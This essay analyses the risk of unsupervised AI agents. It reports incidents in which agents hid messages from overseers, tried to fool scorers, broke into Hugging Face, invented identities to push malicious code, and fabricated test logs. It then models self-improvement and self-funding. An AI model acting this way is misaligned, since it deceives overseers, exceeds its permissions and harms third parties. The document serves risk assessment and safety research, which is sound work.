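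Criminals want a tool for hacking or fraud that nobody can trace to them or switch off, ideally one that keeps running if they lose a server or a partner is arrested. But they also want the proceeds, and an agent that spends its earnings on its own upkeep leaves less for them. This gives them a reason to stay in control, at least of the money.

Governments want models that no foreign supplier can withdraw. According to Özcan and colleagues, the US government treats advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable. An intelligence service could afford to adapt even the largest of them, and it might want an attack tool that keeps working inside a closed network where its makers cannot reach it, which would mean designing the tool to run unsupervised, if only for a while.

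Experimenters act out of curiosity, for research or for attention. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* published versions of a model with its safeguards stripped out, and no other stripped versions of that model could be found. Anyone who wants them has to log in and share contact details, but approval is automatic. That was research into safeguards. Someone less careful could release an agent to see how long it lasted. Some experimenters would want an agent that runs by itself with no one in charge, which for most operators is an expense or a danger, so this group may account for more deliberate launches than its size suggests.

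### Agents that nobody was watching closely

An agent can end up running unsupervised through neglect, without anyone intending it. Robert Wiblin, in a video about a May 2026 report by METR, says that most people who use agents at technology companies let the agents inherit all their permissions and act without asking. If one of those people starts a long job and then changes employer, the agent may keep running with their permissions after they have left. It may also stray from its original task. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of agents with tools and lasting memory, found agents complying with people who were not their owners. A neglected agent of that kind would be open to instructions from any stranger who wrote to it.

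OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that neglect can happen even where people are on call and the alarms work. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and by the end of the month a team had noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

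On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package store offline. Investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later the agents were communicating again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI first linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

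People at OpenAI received several warnings and acted on some of them, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. A lone operator has no security team to review alerts. But the operator has far fewer agents to track, and a surprising bill or a very slow computer is a crude warning.

### What agents did on their own initiative

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

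The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in, so agents given those tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some found they could leave messages in the package store by encoding them in folder names, and roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this as a message board.

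Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They didn't submit it because, according to their written reasoning, they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject an answer reached by the wrong route. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the cheat would have worked. The agents tried instead to fool the scorer. One agent divided the work among hundreds of others, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

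The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly took part. Agents faked tool results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small trials as far as the investigators could see.

Some details may be unreliable. OpenAI defined the period under study, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the published text. The transcripts were so long that METR had most of them read by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators suspected that its interpretations were sometimes too charitable. The number of agents on the board is more reliable because it comes from a plain text search.

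OpenAI's analysis partly explains the behaviour. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The main model involved was an unreleased research model that rarely gave up. OpenAI had unintentionally trained it to break out of intended limits by rewarding solutions that agents reached that way, and this kind of probing became more frequent as one of the training runs went on.

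Later in July, AISI had its own incident during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times in total across seven models. The agents had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

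In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages with accounts that others could reuse, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that a competing company's agent had left behind.

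AISI partly blames its own set-up. In several runs a faulty prompt made the exercise seem impossible without going out of bounds, and the agents had no instructions on how they could use the internet. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure to what extent the agents thought the real people were part of the exercise.

Another case in the same OpenAI statement shows why that uncertainty matters. The testing company Irregular told models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access. They had access by mistake, and the target shared its name with a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the test. The break-in is poor evidence of initiative because it resulted from confusion about where the test ended.

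In *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, Constantin (2026) counted at least four such disclosures within a month. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents that METR had documented across all the major AI companies.

Anthropic produced similar behaviour deliberately, in an experiment with no hacking task. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), its researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model they tried soon treated each other as saboteurs. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes and disguised malicious code, some of which copied itself, as another agent's work.

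The fights ended differently depending on the model. Each model had 120 four-hour runs, and 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But Mythos 5 was also behind most of AISI's incidents a few weeks earlier, so it would be rash to conclude that newer models are simply safer.

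In December 2025, AISI reported that it had seen no spontaneous attempts by models to replicate. The 2026 incidents do not clearly contradict that. The agents at OpenAI broke into other computers to pass a test. In Anthropic's experiment, code that the agents had written copied itself, but the models were not copied. In every case, the agents were pursuing a goal that people had given them, using means that those people had not allowed.

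The December finding is now less reassuring. An agent doesn't need a goal of survival to take over a server if the server would help with its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over someone else's rented machine and used it as a base. An agent could also set up another copy of itself to help with its task. In the spring, agents failed to do this partly because they lacked the skill. METR's May report, as Wiblin summarises it, concluded that agents could start small unauthorised deployments inside AI companies but could not keep them going once people investigated.

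### What carries over to open-weight models

All of these incidents involved closed models, so none of them shows an open-weight model doing the same thing. One of the models was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others were GPT-5.6 Sol and various versions of Claude.

The ability is no longer confined to closed models, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. There is little reason to expect Moonshot's model to be less inclined to go beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models sometimes cheat to earn reward. Developers of open-weight models also train them on hard tasks with automatic scoring, and they have the same trouble keeping every task solvable.

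The protections carry over less well. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that its normal ChatGPT harness and instructions could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. A careful operator of an open-weight model could copy this approach. But each operator chooses the harness and instructions, and one who puts results above everything else will not copy these protections.

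OpenAI could also stop running the model. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the jobs using that family of models and locked away the weights, and two days later it ended all training and inference with the model responsible. It missed one copy, which it found and shut down on 29 July. If the model had been public, OpenAI could have done little more than fix its own systems and warn everyone else.

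The message board, however, grew out of tens of thousands of agents that one company paid to run on shared infrastructure, and few operators of open-weight models could pay for anything similar. Their agents could still meet on public sites, as agents in AISI's tests did on GitHub. That would bring together agents whose operators had never heard of one another, and no single operator could switch off the whole group.

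When a single operator gives an open-weight agent an ordinary task, the risk that the agent escapes supervision on its own initiative is probably small today. The risk rises with hard or impossible tasks, long running times and loose permissions, and people choose all three when they want an agent to work by itself.

### Why the number of operators matters

An unsupervised launch becomes more likely as the number of operators grows. If each of n independent operators has probability p of letting a capable agent run unsupervised, by any route, the chance of at least one unsupervised launch is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on np, the expected number of launches. The table uses p = 1 in 100,000.

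| Number of operators | Expected launches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

With ten thousand operators, making everyone twice as careful would lower the chance from about 10 to about 5 per cent. With a million operators, the chance would still be above 99 per cent. Persuading people to be more careful is a good policy when there are few operators, but when there are a great many it is nearly useless unless it reduces p by orders of magnitude.

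Nobody knows the real values of n and p. An unknown share of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads comes from automated systems and repeat downloads, so the download count does not show how many operators there are. If there were one operator for every hundred downloads, n would be 30,000 and, with p at 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 26 per cent. For a model that needs a server costing several hundred thousand dollars, n might be in the thousands at most. The result also depends on the period p covers. If p is the chance per month, each operator has twelve opportunities a year, and with the same p the chance for 10,000 operators reaches about 70 per cent over the year.

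The philosopher Nick Bostrom, with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, described a related problem that they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each has to judge, imperfectly, whether it would do good. If one person is enough to carry out the action, it happens when the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile, even if all the others disagree.

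Suppose an action's true value is −1 on some scale, and each person's estimate of it is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly judge the action beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 58 per cent in a group of five and 82 per cent in a group of ten. Nobody in the example is reckless or malicious. The chance rises because the most optimistic estimate in a larger group is likely to be higher.

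This description fits an experimenter who thinks a self-running agent would be harmless and instructive, and it fits a developer deciding whether to publish weights equally well. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before its release, to see how dangerous it could become, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The public gets a model of this ability as soon as one developer is satisfied. Criminals also add to p, but they have their own reasons and don't need to make an error of judgement.

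Bostrom and his colleagues suggested that people in this position should give weight to what the others think and hold back if most of them would. This is sensible advice for a few laboratories that know each other, but it is hard for operators of a downloaded model to follow because they mostly don't know who else has it.

The formula wrongly assumes independence. Operators use the same few models and harnesses and copy each other's settings. Copies of one model also behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on building a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The default settings in a popular harness could therefore prevent thousands of launches or, if faulty, release thousands of agents on the same day.

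Suppose a million operators are split into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and everyone in a group launches together or not at all. Each operator's probability of launching, p, is still 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one launch drops from near certainty to about 1 per cent, because there are now only 1,000 independent chances. The expected number of launches is still ten, because any group that launches produces 1,000 at once. Dependence between operators therefore makes launches less likely but much more numerous when they happen. That may be worse for defenders, who have to remove the model faster than it spreads.

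Operators also differ, and a small group can account for most of the risk. If 100 experimenters each had a 1 in 50 chance of launching an agent on purpose, the chance of at least one launch would be 87 per cent, however careful everyone else was. Counting downloads is therefore a bad way to estimate the risk. It would be more useful to know how many people want an agent that nobody controls, and whether they can run a good enough model.

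Most unsupervised agents would probably crash, run out of money or go round in circles until someone noticed. Suppose each of n independent operators has a probability p of launching an agent unsupervised, and each such launch has a probability q of becoming a runaway. The probability of at least one runaway is then 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. With a million operators and p at 1 in 100,000, a q of 1 in 1,000 gives about 1 per cent, while a q of 1 in 10 gives 63 per cent. With many operators, someone will almost certainly launch an agent unsupervised eventually, so the danger depends mostly on q, which depends on whether an agent left to itself can improve, earn enough to keep running or spread.

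## Self-improvement with modest computing power

An unsupervised agent becomes a growing problem if it can make itself more capable. It could rewrite the harness around its model, switch to a better model, retrain its current model's weights, or find a better way to train new models. Hobbyists can afford to change a harness, switch models or fine-tune one. These changes bring real but limited gains. Better training methods could keep producing gains for much longer, but finding them requires computing power for experiments.

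### Rewriting the harness

The best-known self-editing agent is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025. It began as a simple coding agent, and its underlying model never changed. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions and had it edit its own source code. The system then tested the edited agent on programming problems and added it to the archive if it still worked.

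After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The useful edits were ones a human engineer might have made, such as better file-editing tools and a routine for trying several solutions and choosing the best. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly because testing each new version meant running it on many problems.

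Some of this improvement was recursive. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the edits, scores rose at first but levelled off sooner than in the full system. The recursive improvement depended on the task being programming, because an agent that gets better at the test also gets better at editing agents. A 2026 extension called HyperAgents also lets the system rewrite its procedure for proposing edits. The system added a memory and a record of past performance, which also helped on other kinds of task.

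*Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) extends HyperAgents by having the system forecast what an edit would do before testing it. Its average performance over the generations was up to 46 per cent higher than that of HyperAgents, and it still performed better when both systems were limited to the same number of tokens. The forecasts also became more accurate as the system made more of them. Testing is the main expense, so this saving matters a lot to someone with little money.

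Even so, a harness can only bring out abilities that the model already has. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models carry out AI research projects and measured how much computing power their experiments needed. One harness forced Anthropic's Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran. This made the model about 1.4 times as efficient with computing power, though the margin of error includes no gain, and raised the total cost by 53 per cent. At the recent rate of progress, waiting six weeks for a better model would have produced the same gain in efficiency.

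Self-editing agents also need a reliable score. According to *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes fabricated logs of tests it had never run and removed markers that researchers had added to detect fabrication. An agent that can edit its own code can often edit the part that measures success, so without supervision it could spend weeks making edits that raise its score but worsen its performance. An agent that tries to earn money can use its income as a score, which is harder to fake, but income changes slowly and for many reasons, so it is hard to tell which edit helped.

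### Moving to a better model

Switching to a better model is usually the easiest way for an agent to improve a lot. If another company hosts the model, the agent changes a line in its settings. If the agent runs its own model, it downloads new weights and may need a bigger machine. On four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, Opus 5.0 used computing power eight times as efficiently as the older Opus 4.5, a far larger gain than the special harness achieved.

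Open-weight models offer similar jumps in capability. An agent running GLM-5.2 could probably have moved to the much stronger GLM-5.3 without new hardware, because the two share a base model.

Upgrading to newly released models is not recursive self-improvement, because the agent does no research and becoming more capable does not bring the next release forward. The agent can become no more capable than the best public model its hardware can run, but that limit keeps rising. A population of unsupervised agents that upgraded with every release would improve about as fast as open-weight models do, for as long as developers kept publishing them.

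### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning a mid-sized model can cost a few dollars in chip time, and agents have already fine-tuned the models they run on. In the Irregular experiment where an agent did this, agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely to when they could make an obvious fix in the application's code instead. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

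Retraining also had side effects. Irregular showed that a retrained model could memorise sensitive information and repeat it later, and that self-modification could remove a refusal the model had learned. An agent that retrains itself could also unintentionally damage its abilities, and the damaged model would then have to check itself for damage. Keeping the old weights and comparing both versions on a fixed test would reduce this risk, but requires some extra storage and computing.

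The company doubleAI reports a more unusual change in *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026). The model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as its own engineer, using a small program inserted into its network to read the network's internal activity. Its accuracy on problems from two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64 to 71 per cent. This is an early result from a company promoting its own method, and a single gain does not amount to recursive self-improvement. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) tests whether models can edit their own weights and repair damaged copies of themselves, and describes an ability that appears only in larger models. If so, a model running on a home computer may be too small to have it.

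The gains from fine-tuning level off when the agent runs out of better examples to learn from. On tasks with an automatic check, a model can make many attempts, keep the correct ones and train on them. This helps it succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do, but it gets no training examples from tasks it always fails. Developers such as Z.ai have gone much further with the later stages of training, but they have staff who design new tasks and far more computing power to run them.

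### Finding better training methods

A better training method makes every later model cheaper or more capable, and a more capable model may find the next method sooner. This is the kind of self-improvement Good had in mind. TasteVal is the most relevant evidence for small budgets.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed eight research tasks, including choosing training data and training small language models. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, kept the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each project had one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, for at most 40 hours of computing. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

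The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, a difference mostly due to salaries. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The final results improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the best solution at the end of each project, regardless of how much computing it had taken. On that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So recent models reach a good result much sooner, but their final results are not much better. That saves money, but a self-improvement loop also needs each round to produce a result the previous one could not.

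The solutions were not very original either. Another model classified 540 of them and found no truly new components. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined known parts, and a few changed a part substantially. About 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs also contained no inventions. The human experts invented nothing on these tasks, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

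The tasks were also tidier than real research because they provided a quick, accurate score throughout. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models tested roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Good human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A person reading the results can notice when luck has been mistaken for improvement, but an unsupervised agent could build on the error for many rounds.

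### When improvement feeds on itself

Whether self-improvement speeds up or peters out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work of a given quality a fixed set of chips can do. Let C be cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. If r is the number of times S doubles whenever C doubles, then

S ∝ C^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Each time S doubles, the chips do twice as much research per month. But to double S again, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Dividing by the doubled speed gives the time:

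time for next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for last doubling

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this many months:

| r | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 57 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 1.5 |

Progress continues but slows down if r is below 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. With r at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than five years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as the remaining improvements became scarce. Efficiency could still double a few times in quick succession before then, and five doublings would multiply it by 32.

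Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the most detailed study of software research, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and concludes that r may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled such an acceleration in 2025 using a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The parameter ranges in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allow values from 0.14 to 10.

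The estimates are this uncertain partly because researchers have to infer r from a past period when people did the research and when research effort and computing power grew together. Software quality is also hard to express as a single number, since some improvements let a model run on less computing power and others let it do new things.

The value of r in the formula above greatly affects the timing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case in which each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.6. It sets the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With the same first doubling and an r of 0.8, nine doublings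 would take more than seven years.

Making AI more efficient may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two necessary conditions. Research must raise efficiency fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns, and AI must keep taking over, at a sufficient rate, the research tasks that only people can do. If agents cannot tell a real result from luck, an efficiency gain that lets a server run twice as many of them does not fix that weakness.

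Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses a chart based on the same model but concludes that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that threshold, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. Both put current progress below the threshold, but the size of the gap depends on uncertain figures for how much AI helps researchers now.

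### Why chips may set the pace

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose a project takes 40 hours of thinking and programming and 60 hours of running experiments. Researchers who could think and program instantly would cut the total from 100 hours to 60. Even a million such researchers could not finish those experiments any sooner on the same chips.

The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If Opus 5.5's advantage in TasteVal carried over to this project, 60 hours of experiments would shrink to 26. Jaffe and Sherburn treat skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on computing power because doubling that skill has the same effect as doubling the chip's speed.

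A researcher who could predict the result of an experiment could skip it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models can do this on 1,173 past experiments. They found that models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030. This skill is improving much more slowly than models' ability to choose experiments.

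Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can train twice as many models of a given ability. But if they have to test their ideas on models close to the frontier, useful experiments grow as the frontier advances, which cancels the gain. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied data from leading AI companies in 2025 and found that this assumption determines whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips. Researchers and chips could largely substitute for each other when all computing was counted alike, but each was of little use without the other when computing was measured relative to the size of a frontier experiment.

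History is little help in deciding between these results. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have so far depended on continued growth in computing, and nobody has seen what happens when research effort rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. A limited supply of chips will probably slow a self-improvement loop a good deal but not stop it, because some of the replies are clearly partly right. The bottleneck is tighter for a group that starts with few chips.

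### What the laboratories report

The large laboratories have the strongest models and the most chips, so they should be the first to see a self-sustaining loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every working day of its research staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days under human direction.

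People still directed much of the work. They intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents spent very little of their output on high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

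The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher's daily use of agents had reached $2,400, enough to rent about 33 data-centre chips around the clock at $3 an hour each. For many small groups, the cost of one researcher's agents would take up the whole computing budget.

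The average covers large differences between tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved checking on a training run but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming jobs on the software that runs models. A self-improving agent would need to do both kinds of work. If it had to complete five tasks in a row with a 46 per cent chance of success at each, it would complete all five about 2 per cent of the time. Retrying would raise that figure, provided the agent noticed which attempts had failed.

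In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

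This suggests that clever methods matter more than computing power, which would help small groups. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if finding a method takes far more computing power than using it once. A laboratory may run many experiments before a single training run that itself uses little computing power.

### A small group against a laboratory

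The table compares budgets on the assumption that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The largest budget is a round figure for a leading laboratory, and the real one may well be higher.

| Chips | Rent for a year | Operations in a year | Time for a training run of 10²⁶ operations | Projects of TasteVal's size in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $260,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 790 years | 2,200 |
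| 100 | $2.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 79 years | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | $26 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 years | 220,000 |
| 100,000 | $2.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1 month | 22 million |

A group with ten chips can do research by running thousands of small experiments. But even a group with a thousand chips cannot train a frontier model from scratch in any useful time, so both groups have to start from weights that someone else has published.

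To overtake a laboratory, a small group would have to improve its software faster than the laboratory does. Suppose both start with the same software, the laboratory has 100,000 chips and the group has 100, and the laboratory doubles its efficiency every 4.5 months. If progress is proportional to research effort, the group needs 4,500 months for the same doubling. This overstates the time, because large organisations duplicate work and a thousand times the effort rarely brings a thousand times the progress. If progress instead grows with the square root of effort, the group needs 142 months, or about 12 years.

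An r above 1 would not let the small group catch up with the laboratory, because the laboratory's progress would also accelerate, and sooner. A small group doesn't have better AI researchers either. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months at choosing experiments, as they do at most other things, they would have between a sixth and two-fifths of the best closed models' efficiency, given the three-month doubling time. Laboratories also have unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three, and that the latest, from November, is well ahead of anything the company has released.

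Laboratories might deliberately slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. But under the square-root assumption, a two-year pause would let the 100-chip group improve its software by only about 12 per cent through its own work. Other large developers would be far more likely than the group to catch up.

A small self-improvement loop can therefore follow behind frontier models but is very unlikely to overtake them in general ability. Most of its progress would come from downloading better models, with perhaps some extra from its own harness and fine-tuning. It could still surpass frontier models in a narrow skill. For example, a model trained on one company's software, or on an invented query language, can beat a frontier model that was trained on neither. An agent trying to survive without supervision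 might benefit more from a narrow skill, such as running cheaply on unfamiliar machines, than from being better at everything.

The comparison changes if outsiders learn the laboratories' methods. If outsiders have overestimated how much computing frontier models need, more of the laboratories' lead consists of knowledge, which is much easier to steal than chips. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the cuts covered information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

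A leaked method for the first stage of training would be of only limited help to a small group, because the group would still have to carry out the training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 chips 79 years, even with the laboratory's best recipe. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months and every improvement became public, a run started about 28 months from now could produce a model of that quality on 100 chips within a year. By then the group could almost certainly download a better model. A leaked recipe for the later stages of training would be more useful, since the group could apply it to a model it already had.

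Unlike a leak, publication gives everyone the method, including the laboratories. It does not change who is ahead, but it increases what a small budget can achieve. It may also help small groups more than large ones, because a laboratory with many researchers is more likely to have found the method already.

AI agents running small experiments could also find a method that the laboratories have missed. If every chip adds the same chance of finding it, a group with 100 chips is a thousandth as likely to find it first as a laboratory with 100,000. But a thousand such groups together have an even chance of finding it before the laboratory does. The successful group would still have to recognise the discovery, keep it secret and have enough chips to use it. If it published the method, as researchers often do, the laboratories could use it on a thousand times as many chips.

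Discoveries from small experiments also do not always work at scale, and some of the best methods may not show up in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, while a doubling every 4.5 months is more than sixfold a year. The two figures measure different things, but they may also differ because many improvements help large models more than small ones.

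The best argument that a small group might get ahead is based on how efficiently people learn. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the human brain. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10²⁴ operations, which is a sixth of what it took to train Kimi K2.5 and would take 100 chips less than a year. So a method that learned as efficiently as people do could produce a very capable system with modest computing power. But people start with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to find an equally good starting point. TasteVal found no inventions in projects of 40 chip-hours, but that is only weak evidence about what an AI researcher might find in a year on 100 chips.

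## Whether an agent can pay for itself

A small self-improvement loop can keep following frontier models only while somebody pays for its chips. Without a sponsor, the agent has to earn money, hold it, buy compute with it and keep its access to that compute. Failure at any of these steps can stop the loop.

### The self-funding condition

Qu and colleagues say an agent funds itself if its expected revenue covers its running costs (E[R] ≥ C). Those costs include failed attempts, so an agent that succeeds at one job in five pays for an average of five attempts for each fee it collects.

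The condition compares average income with average costs, so an agent can meet it and still lack the money to pay a bill when it is due. For example, an agent that earns $900 at the end of each month and owes $25 a day meets the condition, but it can't pay its first week's bills unless it starts with savings.

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and money, and can shut the agent down by revoking a password. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and meets the condition, but depends on one host. A Level 3 agent can also set up new instances elsewhere, which keeps it going if new copies appear faster than existing ones are removed. A Level 4 agent also revises its own strategies and code when platforms change their rules, testing each change and undoing the bad ones.

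Real systems don't have to reach these levels in order. The prototype virus that runs on its victims' graphics chips copies itself but earns nothing, so it meets part of Level 3 without meeting Level 2.

Each copy of an agent could keep its income in its own wallet, share one wallet with the other copies and the developer, or pay the developer a cut of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear early, because people who build money-making agents usually want the money. With a shared wallet, the developer could also stop the copies by emptying it.

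### A worked example

Running a 27-billion-parameter model on one rented data-centre chip at $3 an hour costs $72 a day. A compressed version of the model fits on a cheaper card, so $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, is a fair guess for an agent that keeps its costs down. Qu and colleagues cite about $1 an hour for running the MiniMax M2.5 model in some configurations. The blogging agent that took in about $200 in a week earned about $29 a day.

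| Rent per hour | Rent per day | Left over from $28.57 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $24 | $4.57 |
| $2 | $48 | −$19.43 |
| $3 | $72 | −$43.43 |

The agent breaks even at a rent of $1.19 an hour if it has no other costs. At $1 an hour, it would still make a small loss if it spent $5 a day on tools and fees, or if a suspended account stopped its income for five days in a month. Even if nothing went wrong, it would take 74 days to save two weeks' rent as a reserve. The figure of $200 a week comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder and may overstate typical income, because people seldom post about weeks in which their agent earned nothing.

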